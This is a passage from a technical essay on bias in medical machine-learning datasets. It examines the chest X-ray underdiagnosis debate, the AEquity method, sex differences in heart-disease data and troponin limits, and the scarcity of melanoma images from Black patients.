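Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model being used in an unbiased setting and asking whether the difference would still exist there. If it would not, the pathway is probably unfair. They also recommend asking whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference, and whether a medical ethicist would think it appropriate to use the group information.

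The guide works well for Alzheimer's disease, since age will still matter wherever doctors use the model. It is harder to apply to the skin clinic. If the clinic uses the model on its own future patients, the barriers to access and the difference in recorded rates will probably remain. A model that ignored the difference would be miscalibrated for those patients. The guide gives the intended answer only if "unbiased" already means that everyone can reach the clinic.

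If "deployment" means the real hospital, labels pose a worse problem. Doctors who overlook a disease in women today may well overlook it next year, so the difference would persist and would be acceptable under the guide.

Imagining an ideal world instead can lead to the opposite error. In the earlier factory example, it would make a model ignore the extra risk of the men harmed by toxic fumes.

It is more useful to ask whether the difference would remain if everyone in the target population had the same examination at the same stage of disease, and doctors applied the same diagnostic standard to all of them. Differences caused by age or the factory would remain, but those caused by missed diagnoses or late referrals would disappear. The difference at the skin clinic would disappear if the target population were everyone in the area, but not if it were only the clinic's patients. Asking this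 question identifies the evidence a developer needs, but does not determine whether a difference is just.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers disagreed over this problem after Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) published *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. The team trained networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. An image has the label "no finding" if its records mention none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease for whom the model predicts "no finding".

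In MIMIC-CXR, the collection from a Boston hospital, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In the NIH collection, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although the figure for patients over 80 was based on only 37 images.

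The groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors would have raised both rates, and that the pattern was consistent only with selective underdiagnosis. But they used one threshold for all patients, so differences in disease rates alone could have produced the same pattern.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made this objection in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. In Stanford's CheXpert collection, between 7% and 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) criticised the study in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*.

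Bernhardt and colleagues also questioned the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. A comparison with radiologists' own annotations gave an F1 score of 0.76 for "no finding". (F1 combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 1.) In one kind of error that Weng and colleagues describe, the software can record a report of "no change from previous" as "no finding", although the patient may still be ill.

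Incorrect labels also undermine the test of the model, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. Suppose 100 women have a disease and doctors recorded 25 of them as healthy. A model that copied the doctors' diagnoses would match every label and so score better than a model that correctly found all 100 cases, because 25 of those would be counted as false alarms.

This argument shows that the test is unreliable, but it does not explain the published results. A model that detected disease doctors had missed would appear to overdiagnose the underserved groups, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in most of them. Missed diagnoses could still have contributed, because they raise the recorded share of healthy patients in a group. A model may then learn to predict good health more often in that group and miss patients whose disease doctors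 did record. The recorded share would also be higher if the group really were healthier, so we cannot tell from the error rates which happened.

The harm from missed diagnoses depends on whether the model's inputs identify the group. If doctors missed a quarter of the sick women in the earlier example, a model given each patient's sex would lower its estimate for women with the finding from 57% to 43%. A model without that information would lower its estimate for everyone with the finding from 71% to 65%, because the men's correct labels would dilute the error.

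To test this effect, Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered labels, and tested them on correct ones. They did this for eleven combinations of image collection and patient group. Networks could identify sex almost perfectly from chest X-rays (AUROC 0.98 or higher) but much less well from photographs of the retina (0.64). The false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUROC for identifying the group was below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to distinguish. All the chest X-ray comparisons were above 0.9, so missed diagnoses are a particular danger with chest X-rays.

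MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest performance gaps. But a model's ability to predict demographics does not prove that it uses them for diagnosis. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) predicted race from the internal features of a disease-detection network with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80. Features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs, with no training on disease, did almost as well, at 0.77 to 0.79.

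The same study tested how far the mix of patients explained the gaps. With the threshold set to give an overall false positive rate of 20%, the rate for "no finding" among Black patients was 3 points above the overall rate in CheXpert and 5 points above it in MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and similar disease rates. The gaps for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and shrank considerably in MIMIC-CXR. Matching by age may explain much of this change, because Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the other groups, and younger patients' X-rays more often look healthy.

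After resampling, the models were still worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients in CheXpert. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, found larger gaps in systems built on a general-purpose X-ray model. Even with resampled test images, performance was about 7% below average for women on "no finding" and about 11% below average for Black patients on pleural effusion. The mix of patients is therefore a good explanation for part of the original result, but not a general defence of such models. Resampling also cannot reveal diagnoses that doctors missed.

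Some of the remaining differences may come from how hospitals take the images. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that 76% of White patients' X-rays were taken from front to back, compared with 66% of Hispanic patients'. Hospitals often use this view for patients who are too ill to stand, so the view can be a clue to both group and illness. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. Treatment can also leave traces in the images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) shows that models were less likely to recognise the condition in images without a drain, although those patients may need the diagnosis most.

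Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to their critics in 2022. According to a short news article (Lee 2022, *Diagnosis*), they accepted points about differences in prevalence, biased training data and automatic labels, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use. The two sides still disagreed on whether a higher underdiagnosis rate is itself evidence of bias. The original paper had argued that equal rates are desirable even when prevalence differs.

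### Evidence from outside the dataset

To tell whether physiology, selection or labelling explains a skew, researchers need information that does not depend on the original clinic and its diagnoses. The most informative approach is to give the same test to everyone in a random sample of the target population. The three explanations predict different results for the 1,000 women in the example.

| Evidence | Physiology | Selection | Labelling |
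|---|---|---|---|
| Disease rate in the clinic's records | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Rate after an accurate test of every woman at the clinic | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Rate after an accurate test of a random sample of all women | 25% | 50% | 40% |

Retesting the clinic's patients would reveal missed diagnoses, but distinguishing physiology from selection also requires testing people who never came to the clinic. Even if everyone takes the same test, it has to work equally well in both groups, because a test designed around men's symptoms would repeat the labelling problem.

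Population registries, which collect diagnoses from a whole region, can show whether one hospital's patients are unusual. They help with selection if the missing patients receive a diagnosis elsewhere. In the example, if nobody diagnoses the 500 sick women who stay away, a registry would count 250 cases among 1,500 women, or 17%, which is further from the true rate of 50% than the clinic's own figure.

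Biopsies can confirm whether a suspicious lesion is cancer, but only for patients whom doctors chose to biopsy. In the skin example from *No Fair Lunch*, the labels are biopsy results, but the sample is still skewed. Autopsies can find disease that nobody diagnosed during life. They give a fair comparison only if pathologists examine similar shares of each group for similar reasons, and their results apply more to people who have died than to patients in general.

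Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mamary and colleagues that compared diagnoses of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) with measurements of airflow. At every level of measured severity, how often the disease went undiagnosed differed by race and sex. Black patients were underdiagnosed more often than white patients, so a dataset of recorded diagnoses would make COPD look rarer in Black patients than it is. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* also says that current COPD rates by race are probably inaccurate. It attributes variation in lung volume to behaviour and environment, and says there is no known racial difference.

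Comparing several hospitals is cheaper than testing a population, and it can provide evidence against a physiological explanation. For instance, the gap in how well a collapsed lung was recognised in men and in women reversed from one X-ray collection to another. But finding the same difference at every hospital would not prove it is physiological, because doctors in many places may share the same habits.

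Researchers may overlook labelling problems because finding them takes a lot of work. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, found that 38% of the instances of bias in its sources concerned who was represented in the data and 19% concerned labels. The review notes that these figures reflect what researchers reported, not how much each problem contributes to unequal performance.

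### AEquity: more data or a different label

New tests and better diagnoses take time, so a developer may first want to know whether to collect more records or change the label. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, offer a method called AEquity that uses a small part of a dataset to choose between the two.

The method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses records and then reconstructs them. The researchers train it on increasing numbers of records from one group with one label, plot the reconstruction error against the number of records, and fit a curve. They use the curve's second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes, to estimate how many records the group needs. The AEquity value is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a difference of 1 means one group needs twice as many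 records as the other. They repeat this for each group and for the groups combined.

| Result | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| The groups' values differ more for one label than for another | Use the label with the smaller difference |
| The combined value is lower than each group's own value | Collect more records from both groups equally |
| The combined value is higher than a group's own value | Collect mainly from the group with the higher value |

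Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on an algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for health, using 1,024 patients, 3% of the data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47 when the label was total cost, meaning that one group needed about 39% more records. The difference was not statistically significant when the label was the number of active chronic conditions. The results therefore supported using chronic conditions, the label that earlier research had already identified as fairer.

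When the method guided the choice of chest X-rays to add, the AUROC gap between Black and white patients shrank by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the disease, but the gaps were small to begin with. The best of the large improvements was for collapsed areas of lung (atelectasis), where the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for white patients. For consolidation, in which fluid fills part of the lung, the gap narrowed but performance fell in both groups. With a larger network, the method recommended ordinary data collection for four of the nine findings.

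Gulamali and colleagues did not look for label bias in the X-rays because they had no better labels for comparison. They cite earlier work in which errors in the "no finding" label were about equally common across race and sex, but more common in patients over 80. The similar error rates across race weaken the case that labelling errors caused the racial gaps in the chest X-ray dispute.

A third test, on deaths in a national health survey of 47,261 Americans, shows a weakness in the method's reasoning. The values for Black and white participants differed by 1.00 when the label was death within one year and by 0.60 when it was death within five years, so the researchers preferred the five-year label. But deaths are much harder to misrecord than diagnoses, and there is no obvious reason why one-year deaths would be recorded less accurately in one group. A difference in AEquity values can apparently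 arise without a labelling error. The researchers also collected more records from Black participants, although the published procedure would have prioritised white participants, who had the higher value (7.0 against 6.6). The performance gap still shrank by up to 80%, which suggests that the extra records helped, but not that the improvement came from using the AEquity values.

AEquity also cannot distinguish the three explanations for the women's records. The records are identical under all three, so any method that uses only the records must give the same answer. AEquity can alert developers to a label that deserves scrutiny, and it is most useful when a plausible alternative label already exists. But where a disease really does look different in women, choosing the label that makes the groups most alike could leave out the women whose disease is least like men's.

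## Heart-disease data with more men than women

Men outnumber women in many of the datasets that researchers use to predict heart disease. Heart disease affects men earlier and, at most ages, more often. But doctors have also missed it in women, and medical studies have recruited mostly men. One dataset can therefore combine a real difference in disease with errors in selecting and diagnosing patients.

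### What physiology explains

The clearest measurements come from studies that follow people without the disease and count who develops it. Kok, Suthahar and colleagues (*High-dimensional machine learning models for prediction of heart failure*, 2025) followed 478,367 members of UK Biobank, a large British health study. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (*Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, 2026) also used UK Biobank to test formulas that predict cardiovascular disease, which includes heart disease and stroke. Castel-Feced, Aguilar-Palacio and colleagues (*Prediction of cardiovascular risk using machine-learning methods. Sex-specific differences*, 2025) studied 52,393 people in Aragón, Spain, with high blood pressure, high cholesterol or diabetes.

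| Event | Source | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure within 10 years | Kok and colleagues | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Any cardiovascular disease within 10 years | Kastrati and colleagues | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Heart attack within 3 years | Castel-Feced and colleagues | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Stroke within 3 years | Castel-Feced and colleagues | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The gap depends heavily on the disease. In Aragón, heart attacks were twice as common in men as in women, but strokes were almost equally common in both, so a label that combines the two, such as "cardiovascular event", shows a smaller difference than a label for heart attacks alone. Women in Aragón had more events in total (299 against 282) despite their lower risk, because the study included more women and they were three years older on average.

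Age also affects who appears in heart-disease data. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) estimates that 3.8% of people under 60 and 9.5% of people over 60 have had a heart attack. Since women develop coronary disease about a decade later than men, the gap between men and women should be wider in records of people in their fifties than in records of people in their eighties. The gap in deaths is smaller, partly because more women live to the ages at which heart disease is most often fatal. It killed about 300,000 women and 350,000 men in the United States in 2017.

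Some of these differences come from behaviour. In UK Biobank, 12.5% of the men smoked, compared with 8.9% of the women, so the difference in heart failure between them is larger than biology alone would produce.

Heart disease also presents differently in women. Heart attacks in women more often come from a tear in the artery wall, a spasm or a travelling clot, according to the World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis* (2026). Nautilus' *New Heart Attack Definitions Could Lead to Better Care for Women* (2026) lists fatigue, nausea and shortness of breath among the subtler symptoms. Doctors diagnose heart attacks by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and women have lower levels of it. Kok and colleagues note that women with heart failure are more likely than men to have a heart that still pumps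 out a normal share of its blood with each beat, rather than one that pumps weakly.

### What physiology does not explain

Favaro (2026), in *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms*, describes Karen Humphrey, who went to a British Columbia hospital at 47 with squeezing in her chest and pain down her arm. Doctors told her her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on more testing, and an angiogram, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, showed a 90% blockage. When the pain came back after treatment, emergency doctors again relied on her troponin and sent her home several times. She finally refused to leave, and had another heart attack while staff were monitoring her.

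Humphrey had textbook symptoms, so an unusual presentation cannot explain the delay. Her sex may explain why her troponin was low, but not why doctors used a limit derived mostly from men. One case cannot show how often this happens, but *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (Straw, Rees and Nachev, 2024) cites an estimate that standard troponin criteria miss one in five heart attacks in women. Each missed case enters the records as a woman without a heart attack, which creates a labelling difference.

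Referral can also distort the data. In 1991 the cardiologist Bernadine Healy described what she called the Yentl syndrome, in which doctors gave women the same treatment as men only after the women had proved to be as ill. Where this happens, hospital records will include too few women, and those included will be unusually sick.

A third effect of recruiting mostly men is that researchers have little information about women, though the studies don't necessarily misstate how often women are ill. *Women's Cardiovascular Disease and Stroke Risk Stratification* (Tiwari, Shrimankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI studies of cardiovascular risk used mixed or mostly male groups, and that evidence of a benefit for women remains limited.

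### Two small datasets

Much of the published research relies on two small datasets in the public repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). One is used to predict death among patients with heart failure. The other, from the Cleveland Clinic, is used to predict whether a patient has a coronary artery narrowed by more than half.

| Dataset | Sex | With outcome | Without outcome | Share with outcome |
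|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Women | 34 | 71 | 32% |
| | Men | 62 | 132 | 32% |
| Cleveland | Women | 25 | 72 | 26% |
| | Men | 114 | 92 | 55% |

The heart-failure data have a group imbalance, with more men than women, but almost no prevalence difference. All 299 patients already had heart failure when two hospitals in Faisalabad, Pakistan, recorded their details in 2015, so the data cannot show whether the condition is more common in men. All of them also had the form of heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly, which is more typical of men. Limiting the data to this form may partly explain why there are fewer women, though women may also have had more trouble reaching a hospital.

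The Cleveland data have both a group imbalance and a prevalence difference. Robert Detrano and colleagues collected them from 303 patients whom doctors had sent for an angiogram in the early 1980s. The disease rates therefore reflect doctors' choices as well as the patients' arteries. In odds,

odds of disease among referred patients = odds among all patients seen × (share of sick patients referred / share of healthy patients referred)

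Among referred patients, the odds of having heart disease are 114/92, or 1.24, for men and 25/72, or 0.35, for women. If doctors were four times as likely to refer a sick patient as a healthy one, whatever the patient's sex, then 24% of the men and 8% of the women they saw had the disease. If doctors recognised the disease less well in women, and were only twice as likely to refer a sick woman as a healthy one, then 15% of the women they saw had it. Both sets of assumptions fit the Cleveland counts exactly.

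If Healy's pattern held at this clinic, the referred women should have been at least as ill as the referred men, but they had narrowed arteries less than half as often. This is only weak evidence against the pattern there, because doctors may have been worse at picking out the sick women, and a woman with disease in the heart's smallest vessels would count as healthy in this data.

### The experiments of Straw and colleagues

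Straw and colleagues first searched for studies that used machine learning and blood tests to predict heart failure. They reviewed 60 papers in full, and only three mentioned sex differences in how well the models worked. None examined race or ethnicity. Where papers reported patients' sex, women were consistently under-represented.

They then rebuilt published models for two UCI datasets. The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees. In each of 100 repetitions, the team trained the models on 70% of the records and tested them on the rest. They tried four kinds of training data (the original mix, equal numbers of each sex, women only and men only) with four sets of input variables, for 16 experiments per dataset. These are the results with the full set of variables.

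| Dataset | Training data | Accuracy, all patients | False negative rate, women | False negative rate, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Original | 84% | 36% | 28% |
| | Balanced by sex | 76% | 85% | 67% |
| | Women only | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| | Men only | 75% | 79% | 65% |
| Coronary disease | Original | 86% | 25% | 13% |
| | Balanced by sex | 88% | 5% | 12% |
| | Women only | 86% | 4% | 23% |
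| | Men only | 83% | 22% | 12% |

For heart failure, women had a significantly higher false negative rate than men in 13 of the 16 experiments, by 3 to 18 percentage points. Straw and colleagues also tried an algorithm designed to equalise error rates. For coronary disease, it narrowed the gap in false negative rates from 28 to 19 points, while accuracy fell from 86% to 83%. For heart failure, it narrowed the gap from 21 to 20 points.

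Straw and colleagues call the coronary data the Cleveland dataset, but their original training set had 522 records, more than the 303 patients in the whole Cleveland collection. They probably used a version that adds patients from the other hospitals in the UCI repository.

#### Small numbers and a fixed threshold

Only 34 women in the heart-failure data died, compared with 62 men. A typical test set contained about 10 of those women, so one more missed death would raise the women's false negative rate by about 10 points. The difference between the men's and women's rates has a typical error of about 10 points, which is larger than the 7.5-point gap under the original training data. The gap counts as statistically significant because the researchers compared 100 repetitions, but these all reuse the same 299 patients, so they cannot show that the gap would recur in other patients. The 12-point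 gap for coronary disease is somewhat better evidence, although it also comes from few sick women (roughly 40, judging by the published rates).

All the error rates use a threshold of 50%, which Straw and colleagues kept because the published models had used it. A patient with a 45% risk of death is therefore predicted to survive. Few clinics would choose such a high threshold for a warning about death, and a lower one would reduce missed deaths in both sexes.

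The difference in disease rates between men and women may partly explain why women had more false negatives and men had more false positives in the coronary data. It cannot explain the gap in error rates for heart failure, where men and women had equal death rates.

The gaps in AUROC between men and women that Straw and colleagues report were apparently calculated from yes-or-no predictions at the 50% threshold, so they cannot show whether the forests ranked women less accurately or only gave them lower scores. AUROC calculated from the scores themselves needs no threshold and could help answer this. The reported gaps almost always match the average of the gaps in sensitivity and specificity, as they would if calculated from yes-or-no predictions. For coronary disease, sensitivity was 11.66 points higher in men and specificity 3.94 points lower, and half the difference is 3.86, the reported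 gap in AUROC.

#### Synthetic women in the test data

To balance the sexes, the team used SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic records with values between those of two similar real ones. If one woman's blood pressure is 120 and another's is 140, a synthetic woman might have 130. Synthetic records belong only in the training data, because testing on them cannot show how well a model works for real patients, and a synthetic test patient may closely resemble a real patient from the training set.

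The test sets almost certainly included synthetic records of women. In the balanced heart-failure experiment, accuracy was 78.39% for women and 73.61% for men, and the overall 76.0% is the plain average of the two. Women must therefore have made up half of the test patients, although they are only 35% of the real ones. The women-only training sets contained 136 records, but the dataset has only 105 women.

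The balancing also seems to have changed how many women died. For each sex,

error rate = π × false negative rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

where π is the share of test patients who died. If π is still 32% for men, their false positive rate must be 7.1%. Straw and colleagues report that the women's was 3.9 points lower, which makes it 3.2%. The women's overall error rate of 21.6% then requires a π of about 22%, although 32% of the real women died.

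Rounding could explain this. The midpoint between a woman who died (1) and one who survived (0) is 0.5, which a computer may round down to "survived". A synthetic woman would then count as having died only if both of the real women used to create her had died, about 10% of the time. Adding 89 synthetic women with a 10% death rate to the 105 real ones gives a combined rate of 22%, the same as the estimate from the error rates.

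In the coronary data, the share of women in the tests who were ill apparently rose instead. If about half of the men were ill, the same calculation gives a rise from about a quarter to about a half. A model usually flags more women when a larger share of the women in its training data were ill. The drop in women's false negatives from 25% to 5% is therefore poor evidence that balancing helps real women, and the rise for heart failure is poor evidence that it harms them.

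Something else probably changed between the heart-failure experiments as well. The men-only models and the original ones both learned from about 136 men, but the men-only models missed 65% of men's deaths and the original ones missed 28%. The 73 women in the original training data can hardly explain that difference. One possible cause is that some experiments used the dataset's column for length of follow-up and others did not. That column partly reveals the outcome, because follow-up ends when a patient dies.

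Straw and colleagues caution that their datasets are small, that synthetic records add no new information, and that the disease may simply be harder to predict in one sex. Their literature review is the stronger part of the study because it shows that researchers rarely looked for the problem.

### Larger studies

More recent studies include far more women with heart disease. Kok and colleagues had data on 2,894 women and 4,213 men who developed heart failure. They measured performance with the C-index, which resembles AUROC but also accounts for when people fall ill.

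| Study | Measure | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kok and colleagues, held-out data | C-index | 0.80–0.82 | 0.78–0.80 |
| Kastrati and colleagues | AUROC | 0.71–0.75 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Castel-Feced and colleagues | AUROC | 0.74–0.79 | 0.69–0.70 |

In all three studies, the models ranked women by risk at least as accurately as men, even though a smaller share of women fell ill. Each study used separate formulas for women and men. The difference in the first row could be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of about 0.01. The Spanish test set contained only about 60 women and 56 men with an event, so its figures are also uncertain. But Castel-Feced and colleagues avoided two of the problems described above by resampling only the training data and choosing a threshold to suit each model. Sensitivity was 66% to 80% for women and 61% to 65% for men.

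Kastrati and colleagues compared three risk equations that medical guidelines recommend: PREVENT in the United States, SCORE2 in Europe and QRISK3 in Britain. All three use different coefficients for women and men, so the same risk factor can change the predicted risk more in one sex than in the other. In the data behind PREVENT, for example, diabetes multiplied the rate of cardiovascular disease by 2.39 in women and 2.18 in men. Kastrati and colleagues suggest that stronger links between risk factors and disease in women may be one reason the equations rank women by risk more accurately than men. Women's records were also more complete than men's in the data behind QRISK3.

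They also report better Brier scores for women. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened, so lower is better, but the score also depends on how common the disease is. With PREVENT's definition of disease, predicting the average risk for everyone of the same sex would score 0.018 for women, whose average is 1.85%, and 0.040 for men, whose average is 4.15%. QRISK3 scored 0.015 for women and 0.030 for men, so the women's lower score mostly reflects their lower rate of disease.

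The equations were not well calibrated, even with separate coefficients for each sex. They usually overestimated risk in both women and men, especially in older people. For QRISK3 with its own definition of disease, when predicted risk rose by 10 points, observed risk rose by only about 2 points in women and 2.5 in men. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population, which may explain part of the error.

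These studies suggest that a lower disease rate in women doesn't have to make predictions worse for them if the data include thousands of affected women and the formula can treat the sexes differently. The studies cannot show whether doctors diagnose women correctly. Kok and colleagues, for instance, counted heart failure only when a hospital had recorded it, so they counted a woman whose heart failure nobody noticed as healthy.

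### Separate troponin limits for women and men

Cardiologists have responded to one source of missed diagnoses by setting different limits for women and men on the troponin blood test. Laboratories usually set the upper limit at the 99th percentile for healthy people. In *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019) used limits of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men. A level of 20 therefore exceeds the limit for women but not for men.

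In August 2026, four cardiology organisations published the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*. According to Nedungadi's summary in *Top Things to Know* (2026), troponin above the sex-specific 99th percentile counts as injury to the heart muscle under the new definition. Diagnosing a heart attack also requires other evidence, such as symptoms or changes in the heart's electrical activity.

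Separate limits give men and women the same false positive rate, because 1% of healthy people of each sex are above their limit. A common limit between 16 and 34 would flag fewer than 1% of healthy women and more than 1% of healthy men, and would miss more heart damage in women than separate limits do. Even with separate limits, positive predictive value can differ between the sexes.

The same troponin level can also mean a different future risk for women than for men. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a study of 19,501 people. Among women, the rate of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death was 9.7 times as high in those with a troponin level of 10 nanograms per litre as in those whose troponin was barely detectable. Among men, it was 5.6 times as high. *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* treats evidence of this kind as one of the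 main arguments for separate limits.

The choice of test and diagnostic limits can greatly change how many women are diagnosed with a heart attack. In *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) studied 1,126 patients with a suspected heart attack or related condition. With a more sensitive test and separate limits for women and men, the share diagnosed with a heart attack rose from 11% to 22% among women and from 19% to 21% among men. A dataset of the same patients would therefore have shown a clear difference in prevalence between the sexes under the old method and almost none under the new one.

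More diagnoses have not yet clearly improved patients' health. Lee and colleagues analysed a trial in which ten Scottish hospitals switched, in random order, to a more sensitive test with separate limits for women and men. Among 48,282 patients, the switch raised the number with recorded heart-muscle injury by 42% in women and 6% in men. But among women with such an injury, the share who had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year was 18% before the switch and 17% after it.

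The extra diagnoses in women may not be leading to enough treatment. After the switch, 15% of women with heart-muscle injury had a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 34% of men. A researcher quoted in TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury* warned that identifying people at risk won't improve outcomes unless doctors act to lower that risk. But some of the difference may be appropriate, because a procedure to open a blocked artery doesn't help a patient whose injury has another cause. The extra diagnoses may also include milder cases that gain less from treatment.

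Kimenai, Lindahl and colleagues (2020) examined a similar change in Sweden in *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay*. Heart-attack diagnoses rose by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men, according to *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin*, with no clear change in cardiovascular outcomes (hazard ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Since men's diagnoses rose almost as much, the more sensitive test may have mattered more there than the lower limit for women.

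The Canadian trial CODE-MI should separate these two effects better, because it changes only the limit for women. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn* lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting. Rubini Giménez, Koechlin and colleagues write in *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I* that it is unclear whether separate limits make diagnosis more equitable than a common one.

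When a hospital lowers its troponin limit for diagnosing heart attacks in women, the number it records may rise suddenly because of the new definition alone. A model trained on the older records would underestimate women's risk by the new standard. Developers can check for this if the dataset includes each patient's troponin level, the limit in force at the time and the final diagnosis.

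## Skin-disease images with few dark skin tones

A large study of heart disease can include thousands of women, but melanoma on dark skin is so rare that even a representative collection of American melanomas would contain very few examples. The rarity of melanoma does not explain why skin-image collections also have few pictures of eczema, infections and harmless spots on dark skin.

### Melanoma risk and stage at diagnosis

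About 1 in 33 white Americans will develop melanoma during their lives, compared with 1 in 200 Hispanic and 1 in 1,000 Black Americans, according to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Melanoma Skin Cancer*. Cancer registries show a similar gap between white and Black Americans. CDC's *Melanoma Incidence and Mortality, United States–2012-2016* (2019) gives yearly rates of 24.9 new cases per 100,000 white people and 1.0 per 100,000 Black people. *Trends in Melanoma Incidence, Prevalence, Stage at Diagnosis, and Survival* (Okobi, Abreo and colleagues, 2024) gives rates of 30.2 and 0.9 for 2021. At the 2021 rates, roughly 1 in 41 white people and 1 in 1,400 Black people would develop melanoma over an 80-year life.

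Black patients tend to be diagnosed later. In *MST-AI*, Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues (2025) cite figures showing that the cancer had spread beyond its original site in 34.1% of non-Hispanic Black patients, 21.0% of Hispanic patients and 12.6% of non-Hispanic white patients. Okobi and colleagues report five-year survival, after allowing for other causes of death, of 67.6% for Black patients and 93.2% for white patients. Late diagnosis probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because *Precision Oncology in Melanoma* reports lower survival among Black patients even within stage I and within stage III.

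Part of the recorded gap in risk may come from who gets examined. Dhaliwal, Greene and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence of melanoma in situ among racial and ethnic minorities*, compared invasive melanoma with melanoma in situ, the earliest form, which is confined to the top layer of skin. Between 2004 and 2019, the rate of invasive melanoma was 43 times as high in white people as in Black people, while the rate of melanoma in situ was 88 times as high. These rates are not adjusted for age, which makes both ratios larger. Doctors find more melanomas in situ when they screen more people, and Dhaliwal and colleagues suspect that some of these diagnoses reflect closer surveillance rather than more disease.

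But surveillance cannot explain most of the gap. If doctors had found as many melanomas in situ per invasive melanoma in Black patients as in white patients, the ratio of 88 would have fallen only to 43. Death rates, which depend less on screening, also differ widely. The CDC reports 2.9 deaths a year per 100,000 white people and 0.4 per 100,000 Black people. This sevenfold gap understates the difference in how often melanoma occurs, because the disease kills a larger share of Black patients than of white patients.

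### How many of 10,000 melanomas

CDC counted an average of 77,698 new melanomas a year. A sample of 10,000 with the same proportions would look like this.

| Patients | New cases a year | Cases in a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 73,395 | 9,446 |
| Black | 372 | 48 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 239 | 31 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 190 | 24 |
| Other or unknown race | 3,502 | 451 |

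*Association Between Area Deprivation Index and Melanoma Stage at Presentation* cites registry data for 2010 to 2018 in which 0.4% of melanoma patients were non-Hispanic Black.

Group imbalance and a difference in prevalence both reduce the number of Black patients. Black people made up 12% of the American population in 2010, so about 1,200 of the 10,000 patients would be Black if everyone had the same risk. Because Black people have a lower risk, the number is 48.

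With so few Black patients in the data, a model's performance on them barely affects its training. Ordinary training would lower the model's estimated probability of melanoma from 80% to 30% for every Black patient who has it if this raised the estimate for every other patient with melanoma from 80% to 80.4%.

Testing is even harder. If developers keep a tenth of the records for the final test, it will include about 5 Black patients with melanoma and 945 white ones. A measured sensitivity of 80% would have a typical error of 18 percentage points for the Black patients and 1.3 points for the white ones. Reducing the error for Black patients to 3 points would require about 178 of them, and a test set that kept the real proportions of Black and white patients would need some 37,000 melanomas to include that many.

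Developers could find 178 Black patients much more easily by looking for them specifically. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the national cancer registry programme, projects 112,000 new melanomas in the United States in 2026. About 540 of these would be in Black patients if their share has not changed. Useful research can start with fewer patients. *Acral melanoma detection using a convolutional neural network for dermoscopy images* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used 350 images of melanomas on hands and feet from only 81 patients. This suggests that a few large hospitals could build a usable collection by pooling their cases.

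### What image collections contain

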